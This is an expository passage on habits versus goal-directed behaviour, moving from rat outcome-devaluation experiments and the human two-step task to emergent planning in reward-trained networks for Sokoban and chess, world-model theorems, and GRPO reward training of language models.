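In the T-maze, the animal with stored values and the animal with a model behaved differently only when the cheese was spoiled. In 1981 two psychologists at Cambridge published a version of that test on real rats, using a lever instead of a maze. The procedure, called outcome devaluation, became the standard test of whether an animal acts from habit or because of what it expects to get.

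### Spoiling a rat's food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the group averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

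Both groups had been ill and had come to avoid one food, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. Associations between the box and the avoided food don't explain it either. In one of the two experiments, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so a box that reminded rats of the avoided food should have discouraged both groups.

Classical conditioning to the lever might have explained the result, since a rat can be drawn to an object it associates with food and lose interest when the food loses its value. In 1996 Dickinson and other colleagues tested this with a single pole that rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it, which attraction to the pole can't explain.

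Psychologists call such an action goal-directed. According to Dolan and Dayan, the action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that result when it acts. A rat that passes the test meets both requirements, but it has to look only one step ahead, from a press to a pellet.

### Why the lever delivers nothing

If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, a rat without a model would soon stop pressing too. In the T-maze, the model-free animal needed five bad visits to change its preference, but a rat can press a lever five times in a few seconds. An experimenter who counted presses over half an hour would barely notice the delay.

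Because the test delivers no pellets, the rat can't learn from pressing that they have become unpleasant. Both groups gradually press less because pressing earns nothing. But if the group that learned to dislike the pellets presses less from the start, it must be using what it learned away from the lever.

### A second taste

A rat with a good model can still fail the test if it hasn't found out that the food is bad. In the early 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing a lever for sugar solution, then made them ill with a single injection of lithium chloride. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the solution again before it. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that illness doesn't make a rat value a food less until the rat tastes the food again and finds it disgusting.

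Robert Rescorla questioned this after finding that rats pressed less even without tasting the food a second time. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the food. They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half received the injection right after a session with sugar and half six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected right away performed the second action less but the first just as much. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also performed the first action less.

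Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to classical conditioning. The drop in the first action is better evidence of a model, because tasting sugar away from the chain and lever could not have corrected a stored value for using them.

### When rats go on pressing

In 1982 Adams reported that extended training could make rats keep pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. After 100 rewarded presses, these rats pressed less than the control group, but after 500 they pressed about as much. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many later studies repeated the finding.

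Whether a habit forms depends on the reward schedule as well as the number of presses. On a ratio schedule, food follows a certain number of presses on average, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time earns food, so extra presses earn almost nothing. Dolan and Dayan report that long training on interval schedules, with one action and one food, is especially likely to produce habits. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule and still pressed less after free access to alcohol, even when they had completed at least 100 sessions.

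Sensitivity to devaluation can also increase with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to the devaluation of a food after two or eight sessions but sensitive after 16. A clear signal to respond may make habits form faster. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats saw the lever slide into the box at the start of every trial. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive by the sixth.

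A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food after long training may still know what the lever does. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily disabled the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that had trained for a long time. The rats again pressed less for a devalued food, so they must have kept the knowledge without using it. Failing the test can therefore show that a habit controls an action, but not that the animal has no model.

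### Free food

Another test leaves the food as good as ever and removes the reason to work for it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of how much an action achieves:

contingency = probability of the outcome after the action − probability of the outcome without it.

Suppose food follows 10 per cent of a rat's presses and never comes otherwise, so the contingency (the difference between the two probabilities) is 0.10. The experimenter then also gives food in 10 per cent of the moments when the rat isn't pressing, which lowers the contingency to 0. A habit that grows whenever food follows a press should survive, because each press brings food as often as before, but a rat that knows what pressing achieves should stop, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

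This test has a weakness that devaluation avoids. Food keeps arriving, so a rat with stored values could learn that doing nothing now brings as much food as pressing, and stop because pressing takes effort.

A version with two rewards is more informative. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets worked for two juices, and the experimenters gave them one juice free. The monkeys responded less when the free juice was the one they were working for than when it was the other. If they liked both juices equally, the value of doing nothing should have risen by the same amount each time, so the monkeys seem to have known which juice each action earned. (They may also have tired of a juice they were getting free.)

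### Mealworms and crickets

At least one invertebrate appears to have passed the devaluation test. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, trained mealworms (beetle larvae) to enter one branch of a Y-shaped maze for a slice of apple. The next day they took 20 that remembered the branch and fed them outside the maze. Ten ate apple and then received a drop of lemon juice, which mealworms dislike. The other ten ate wheat bran before the lemon juice. When the mealworms were returned to the maze, now without food, none of the apple group visited the trained branch on the first trial, while all of the bran group did. Over five trials, visits to that branch averaged 14.5 per cent in the apple group and 58 per cent in the bran group.

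The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the mealworms may not have known which branch led to apple. Dissegna and colleagues gave the same score to a mealworm that chose the other branch and to one that reached neither end within five minutes. All the mealworms had eaten apple in the maze but never bran, so if the maze reminded them of apple, the apple group might have refused to move. Adams and Dickinson's rats had eaten both foods in the same box, which rules out this kind of explanation. A trace of apple left in the branch could also have repelled the apple group directly. Repeating the experiment with apple in one branch, bran in the other and a fresh maze for the test would answer both objections.

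Dissegna and colleagues did not change the contingency, and nobody appears to have reported an invertebrate that passed that test.

The evidence is better for devaluation after classical conditioning. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets*, reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned that a smell came with water. Crickets given four pairings in one day showed no preference for the smell once they had drunk their fill, but those given four pairings a day for three days still preferred it. Twelve pairings in one day did not have the full effect, so the spacing of training mattered as well as the amount. This looks much like the rats' change from goal-directed pressing to habit, but the crickets were responding to a signal, and their actions in training had not produced the water.

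### Letting the surer system decide

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that animals use stored values to make habitual choices and a model to make goal-directed ones. In their account, an animal has both systems, and each estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is. When the systems disagree, the animal follows the less uncertain one.

Early in training, planning usually gives more certain estimates than habit does. The stored values behind habits improve with practice, but searching through future steps remains prone to error.

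Suppose a planner's estimate is typically off by 2, and a stored value by 20 divided by the square root of the number of rewarded presses. After 25 presses the stored value is off by 4, so the planner controls the choice. After 100 the two errors are equal, and after 400 the stored value is off by only 1 and controls the choice. If the food then turns bad, the stored value is wrong, but its uncertainty doesn't rise because the rat hasn't yet had a bad result from pressing, so the rat keeps pressing.

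The account also explains why an action close to food can remain goal-directed for longer, because the search from there is short and leaves little room for error. The two-action experiment fits this explanation, though Balleine and colleagues attribute its result to classical conditioning.

One difficulty is that an animal seems to need to plan before it can know how uncertain its plan is, in which case the habit saves no effort. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* instead proposes that an animal weighs what it might gain by deliberating against the time deliberation takes. Under this rule, it would stop planning once practice had made a surprise unlikely. Either rule can produce habits after long training, so we can't tell from the rats' behaviour at the lever which one they use.

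### The two-step task

Devaluation gives an experimenter one informative test per animal. In 2011 Daw and colleagues published a task that produces informative choices throughout a session. A person first chooses between two pictures, which we can call left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and a red one 30 per cent, and right has the opposite odds. On the coloured screen, the person chooses between two more pictures, each of which has some chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

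Trials on which a rare transition leads to a reward best distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone chooses left, which rarely leads to the red screen, but lands on red and wins. A learner with stored values credits the choice of left and becomes more likely to repeat it. A planner credits the red screen, so it becomes more likely to choose right, which leads there more often.

If the planner had rated both screens at 0.5 and now rates red at 0.6, it calculates

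left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

It therefore becomes more likely to switch. The two systems also disagree when a rare transition leads to no reward.

| What happened on the last trial | Stored values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
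| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Daw's group tested 17 people on 201 trials each. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as stored values predict, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. A mixture of the two systems fitted the data best, with a weight of about 0.4 on planning for a typical person. Dolan and Dayan report that people varied widely. People doing a demanding second task at the same time relied much more on stored values, while a drug that raises dopamine made people plan more.

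A related experiment by Jan Gläscher and colleagues resembled Tolman's work on latent learning. People learned the transitions first and only afterwards heard what each end point was worth. They used this information from their first choices, which they could not have done by relying on stored values. Dolan and Dayan add that this advantage for planning faded quickly, even though nothing had contradicted the model.

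The mixture in the original task may partly reflect participants' confusion about how the task worked. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people given clearer instructions, with a story to explain the transitions, behaved almost entirely like planners. Some people who seemed to use stored values may have been planning with a wrong model.

The planner's pattern can also appear without planning at the moment of choice. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out that someone could learn a rule such as "if the last win was on red, choose right". After enough practice, that rule produces all four entries in the planning column from remembered events and stored values. A neural network trained only by reward can also produce the pattern. The pattern therefore shows sensitivity to the transitions, but to find out whether a person can work out a new answer, an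 experimenter has to change the transitions or the value of an end point.

### Do habits store values?

A person who repeats a choice because it paid last time is still responding to reward, which is odd behaviour for a habit. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits store no values at all. In their theory, each time an animal performs an action in a situation,

new habit strength = old strength + rate × (1 − old strength),

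and the strength of the actions it didn't take falls towards 0. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. With a rate of 0.1, an action that starts at 0 reaches 0.88 after 20 repetitions, whether they earned anything or not. This is close to Thorndike's Law of Exercise.

Rewards still matter indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system chooses rewarding actions and so repeats them. Habits take over more readily when the animal can see little connection between its actions and its rewards, which would explain why interval schedules favour habits.

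The two theories predict different things when a response is no longer rewarded: a stored value falls each time the expected reward doesn't come, whereas a habit without values grows stronger each time the animal responds, until something else overrides it. The theories also differ over the two-step task, where the tendency to repeat rewarded choices doesn't measure habit if Miller and his colleagues are right.

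Claire Gillan and colleagues had already found some support for that in 2015. People who planned more in the two-step task were less likely to keep responding for a devalued reward, but how much people relied on stored values in the task did not predict whether they would keep responding. Under the 2005 account, relying on stored values and responding for a devalued reward come from the same system, so the two measures should have been correlated.

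Anne Collins went further in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reanalysing experiments in which people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Earlier models had explained their gradual improvement by stored values and working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind for a few seconds. Collins found that working memory and a habit without values explained the data better. When people had many pictures to learn, they repeated earlier mistakes more than they should have if each mistake lowered the value of the wrong key. Habits could still help because working memory guided people to the correct key often enough for repetition to strengthen that choice.

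Each picture in these experiments had a fixed correct answer, and people can often remember such answers after one success. Stored values would be more useful when rewards are uncertain and change slowly, as they do in the two-step task. The dopamine experiments also give good reason to think that animals learn from errors in predicting reward. Collins's result makes it risky to infer stored values from a gradual human learning curve, but it doesn't show that people never use stored values.

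### Practising people into habits

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have repeated the overtraining result in people. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. According to Dolan and Dayan, those with little training then pressed less for that snack, while those with extensive training did not.

In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failures to produce such an effect, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. A 2022 study of about 550 people in four laboratories also found no general effect of longer training.

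People have habits outside the laboratory, so the tests may be missing them by allowing too much time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing a particular key for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. People who had practised for days often pressed the old key if they had to respond within about half a second. When they had longer, they pressed the correct one, so a slower test would have missed the habit.

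This experiment changed which response was correct but not the reward, so it doesn't fully restore the case that overtraining produces habits. It does suggest that passing the devaluation test doesn't always prove a person has no habit. The person may have started to act from habit and corrected it in time.

### Model-based judgements without deliberation

The 2005 account has encouraged psychologists to assume that quick, automatic judgements use stored values and slow ones use a model. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,572 people, reported in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*. In one, 989 people played a game in which they tried to fatten a piglet. For some of them, pine cones made a machine dispense food, which made the piglet grow, and seeds made the machine dispense water, which made the piglet shrink.

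After 20 rounds, some players learned that food and water had swapped their effects. Others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Either change made seeds the better choice, but the players saw no pine cones or seeds while learning about it. Melnikoff and Kurdi then measured how quickly players could sort the two objects together with pleasant or unpleasant words, a test meant to reveal automatic preferences. The preference for pine cones averaged 0.38 among players who learned of no change and about 0.2 in each of the other two groups. In the third experiment, which used a different measure, the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

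An earlier study had found no such shift, but it used imaginary social groups instead of pine cones and seeds. Melnikoff and Kurdi's first experiment may explain the difference, because people judged the group that first brought them points to be morally better and kept that judgement after what the group predicted had changed.

The results are good evidence that a model can alter automatic preferences, but they don't show that people consulted the model during the quick test. The players had watched ten examples of the new arrangement and could have worked out then that seeds were better. In that case, the test would have measured a stored value they had already revised, much as Dyna updates its values from simulated steps before it acts.

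### Rats that change their minds at once

Experiments in which animals divide their time between two sources of reward pose a different challenge. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein described a pattern that psychologists call matching. On interval schedules, if one lever provides six rewards a minute and another provides three, an animal spends about two-thirds of its time at the first.

The Law of Effect can explain this. Suppose a rat spends half of each minute at each lever. The first lever gives it 12 rewards per minute spent there and the second gives 6, so it shifts towards the first. Once it spends two-thirds of its time there, both levers give 9 rewards per minute spent, and it has no reason to shift further. But to get from an old balance to a new one, the rat has to try the divisions of its time in between for long enough to compare them.

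In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel argues that rats change their behavior too quickly for the Law of Effect to explain. He and his colleagues rewarded rats with electrical stimulation of the brain for holding down either of two levers. One lever could give rewards up to nine times as often as the other, and the rates changed without a signal partway through each two-hour session. Over more than 100 changes, the rats often moved to a new division of time between the levers within five visits to each, and sometimes within one. They began to shift about as soon as the rewards gave any evidence of a change.

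Gallistel proposes that matching is an inborn policy that never changes. The rat estimates the income from each lever, and those estimates set its chance of leaving a lever at each moment. That chance doesn't depend on how long the rat has already stayed, as with the runs of *E. coli*. When the estimates change suddenly, so does the rat's behaviour.

He also points out that people and pigeons match even in tasks where matching earns them the least. This doesn't favour his theory over the older one, because a learner that only compares current returns would also match in those tasks.

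The speed of the shifts is strong evidence against slow policy adjustment but weaker evidence against learning from stored values. A learner with a high learning rate can revise a value after a few rewards, and these rats had reason to weight recent rewards heavily because the rates changed every session. Gallistel objects that averages over so few rewards are noisy and would often send the rat the wrong way. He suggests that rats detect a change and discard older evidence. Yet in 2004 Leo Sugrue, Greg Corrado and William Newsome found that a running average of recent rewards predicted monkeys' choices well in a similar task.

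The income estimates record only how much each lever provides, so they are stored values, although Gallistel describes them as a model of the world. A rat that relied only on these estimates would fail the devaluation test.

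## Game-playing networks and the planning they learn, 2013 to 2026

A psychologist has to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it relies on stored values or a model. People who write game-playing programs should find it easier to tell, because they choose the learning rule and can read every number inside the program. For a few years they did, since a program either learned values from play or searched ahead with a model, and its designers knew which. Then researchers began to find signs of planning in networks built without a model.

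### Programs with and without a model

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, introduced DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It used Q-learning, but the games have too many possible screens to store a value for every action on each one. DQN therefore estimated these values with a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network took in the last four frames and produced a value for each joystick move, and DQN used prediction errors to adjust the weights.

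By 2015 DQN had reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. Stored values can produce this apparent foresight, just as they led the animal in the T-maze past a crumb to the cheese. DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs a long run of correct moves before the first reward.

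AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go as its model. Before each move it searched hundreds of possible continuations, using a network that suggested moves to try and estimated how good the resulting positions were. It then trained the network to match the moves the search had favoured and the result of the game, so each search improved the network that guided the next one. MuZero, from 2019, learned its model instead of being given the rules. The model predicted rewards, values and good moves but did not have to predict what the board would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also played Atari games.

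Danijar Hafner's Dreamer programs instead use a learned model to train a policy on simulated sequences of actions, much as Dyna did with its simulated steps. During play, they act on the policy without searching. In 2023 DreamerV3 became the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, and in 2025 Dreamer 4 collected them after learning only from recordings, without practice in the game. Another line of programs, TD-MPC, uses a learned model to compare short sequences of actions when choosing what to do.

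*World Models* (2026), a survey of such programs, still treats the difference between learning a model and learning directly from reward as fundamental. The two kinds of program do learn differently, but "model-free" only means that nobody supplied a model or trained the network to predict the results of its actions. Training strengthens whatever computation earns more reward, and in some games that computation might be planning.

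### A planner's choices from a reward-trained network

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues tested this possibility with the two-step task, which distinguishes planners from learners that rely on stored values. They used a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, and included its last action and reward in its input. They used a model-free rule to adjust the network's weights over many runs of the task, then froze the weights and tested it on new runs.

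The network still adapted to changing rewards, and it chose as a planner would. After a win that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch to the other first choice. Its weights were fixed, so it must have adapted through its activity, which carried a record of recent choices and results. Slow learning from reward had produced a fixed rule with a short memory, as natural selection did in *E. coli*, but the network's rule could do much of what we would otherwise call learning.

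This doesn't show that the network worked out where each choice would lead. It could instead have learned a rule of the kind Akam and his colleagues had described, such as "after a win on red, choose right". A harder test would present a new problem every time, so that no short list of rules could cover all the answers.

### Time to think in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle of this kind, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels using a learning rule related to Williams's REINFORCE, with the network's own estimate of future reward as the baseline.

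The network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, it makes three passes, or "ticks", through all three layers, updating each square's numbers from those of nearby squares. The design doesn't specify what a push does, but it lets information spread across the board from tick to tick.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. A program that simulated future moves with an explicit model solved 84 per cent. When Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. A pause would not improve a stored response, so the network must have been computing something useful while it waited.

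Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour like this, whatever happens inside the network. That is a reasonable way to measure a useful ability, but it can't distinguish planning from a large collection of learned rules of thumb that take several ticks to produce an answer.

### Reading a route before the first move

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

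To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which multiply the network's internal numbers by their own weights and add up the results to get a score for each possible answer. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and, if so, whether the next one would go up, down, left or right. Another predicted whether the player would later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and had 160 weights.

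A powerful enough probe could work out a route that the network hadn't found. Bush and colleagues therefore trained other probes on the board itself, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the network's memory. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input of the memory probes hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store the direction of a future push at the square where the push will happen.

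Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of arrows, and in many levels the arrows trace complete routes from boxes to targets before the player has moved. The routes grow from tick to tick, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It can save much work because two short searches that meet in the middle usually cover fewer possibilities than one long search.

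In some levels the network began with an obvious route that a wall or another box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks.

These observations don't show that the network uses the routes. To test whether it does, Bush's group built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long path to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short path. The researchers then changed its memory as it played, adding the pattern that a probe reads as "never" to squares along the short path, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long path. They counted a success only if the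 network solved the level by the long path. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Player took the long path | Control | Box took the long path | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored routes affect what the network does. The routes also developed during training alongside the benefit from extra thinking time. Among versions saved during the first 50 million steps, those with more readable routes gained more from the extra time. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network appears to reject a bad one.

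### Information that a network may not use

A probe can find information that has little effect on behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes similar probes trained on another network of this design and tested on difficult standard levels. The probe for box pushes correctly predicted about 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps ahead. When the researchers changed the network's memory to alter a box's direction, the box moved as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The probe for the player's movements also predicted well, but the same kind of change redirected the player in only 7 per cent of cases.

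Differences in method may explain the apparent conflict between the second figure and Bush's success with the player's path. Bush's levels offered two workable routes, and his group changed several squares at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the player's current square, often pushing the network towards a bad move. A network that is planning should resist that kind of change, and the one they tested often returned to a better route once the interference stopped.

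The 2024 study also explained why the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The stored routes also improved faster during circles than at other times. The network seems to have learned to circle to gain more time to plan.

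Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gave each complete plan a value and chose the highest, though they had little confidence in this negative result. A later paper from the same laboratory went further by studying the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular numbers at each square stand for particular directions of movement, so nobody needs a probe to read them. They then worked out how the network builds a route:

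1. Some weights mark the squares beside boxes and targets as possible starts and ends of a route.
2. Others extend each route by a square or so at a time. If a box would move right from one square, they activate "right" on the next square along. Separate weights do the same in reverse from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend routes carry these back along a blocked route and erase it.
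4. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers cleared the information that these numbers carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. Clearing the other numbers led it to solve 10.5 per cent fewer. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights behind the last step left both routes active. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by strengthening the weights that extend routes. The main features appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts.

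The weights in the second step contain part of a model, because they represent which square a push leads to. The network uses this information to discard routes before trying them, so it meets a reasonable definition of planning. But it compares routes crudely. It doesn't calculate the length of each one, and usually picks the shorter only because it connects a box to a target sooner.

A network like this could plan well and still fail a version of the spoiled-cheese test. It works out a new route for each level, but its weights mark every target as a place to push boxes. If the game began to deduct points for one target, those weights would stay the same, like a habit, until further training changed them.

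This result does not mean that a learned planner always beats a designed one. A larger network from Guez and colleagues solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent in ten hours. *Thinker* (2023) describes a compromise in which a program learns how to use a learned model. The program did well at Sokoban with 20 steps per move, most of them imagined, whereas standard tree search had needed about 2,000 simulations.

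### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet its rating on the website Lichess is above 2,600.

In one chess puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move before it outputs the knight's. The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different right answer, then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered board into its run on the original. Copying the square where the player's second move would land, h4 here,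 typically had an effect large enough to cut the chance of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most damaging of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would cut it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting the strength of this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections, greatly reduced the network's chance of choosing the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when used on a network with random weights.

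The evidence comes from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because those were the most likely to require looking ahead. They followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network does consider alternatives and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting both players' moves), but that this varies greatly with the position.

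Looking ahead doesn't always determine the network's move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", where it favours the right move partway through its computation and then abandons it. The paper attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. The network can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever for a devalued food although they still knew what the lever did.

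Leela is also a weaker example of planning that arises from reward alone than the Sokoban network is. This version learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, so it was trained to reach the same answers as a planner.

Both games may favour planning. The rules never change, the whole board is visible, and each network has a separate place in its memory for every square. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in the original kind when it plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

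### Must a capable agent contain a model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its world works from its choices alone.

Their agent chooses actions to achieve a goal it is given. A goal may be a sequence, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between sequences. The world has a finite number of situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another never changes. The agent sees its whole situation and doesn't choose at random. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

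Suppose an attempt to turn left at a slippery junction in a maze succeeds seven times in ten. An experimenter who doesn't know this can give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent must first ring a bell or press a lever, then attempt the turn ten times. If it rang the bell, it meets the goal by succeeding at most six times. If it pressed the lever, it must succeed more than six times. The chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so a good agent presses the lever. If the experimenter changes "six" to "seven", the chance of at most seven successes is 62 per cent, so a good agent rings the bell. From this switch between six and seven, the experimenter can infer that the turn succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

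If *P* is the true probability, the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* at 0.7 and *δ* at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore reveal a more accurate model. The theorem does not cover agents that only aim for an immediate result, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities.

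*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may act at random and may see only part of its situation. It also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

The requirement that the agent be competent is harder to relax. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short on some of the goals, a false model can fit its behaviour as well as the true one. Real agents fall short on many goals. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. But their simulated world had only 20 situations and five actions, and nothing guarantees the same result in a larger one.

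"Contain" also has a weak sense in the theorem. An agent could be nothing more than an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. The experimenter at the slippery junction could recover the probability from the table, although the agent never calculates anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem on causal models leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all.

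A real agent could store such a table only for a tiny world, so a capable one probably has to compute its answers from something more compact. This storage limit is a good reason to expect models in agents with many goals, but it isn't part of the proof. The Sokoban network has only one kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and researchers found its partial model only by examining the weights.

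## Reward training and planning in language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works with text and can attempt almost any task a user describes, whereas the Sokoban network learned only one. Two kinds of training set the model's weights, and only the second is trial-and-error learning. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

In the first kind of training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The right answer is the same whatever the model predicts, so this is closer to classical conditioning than to Thorndike's puzzle boxes.

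In the second kind, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In 2022 OpenAI trained models this way using people's rankings of answers. From 2024, AI companies increasingly used problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

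### Four answers to one question

A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with a chain of reasoning before the result. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
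3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.
4. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update is essentially Williams's, with the group's average as the baseline and limits on how much the policy can change.

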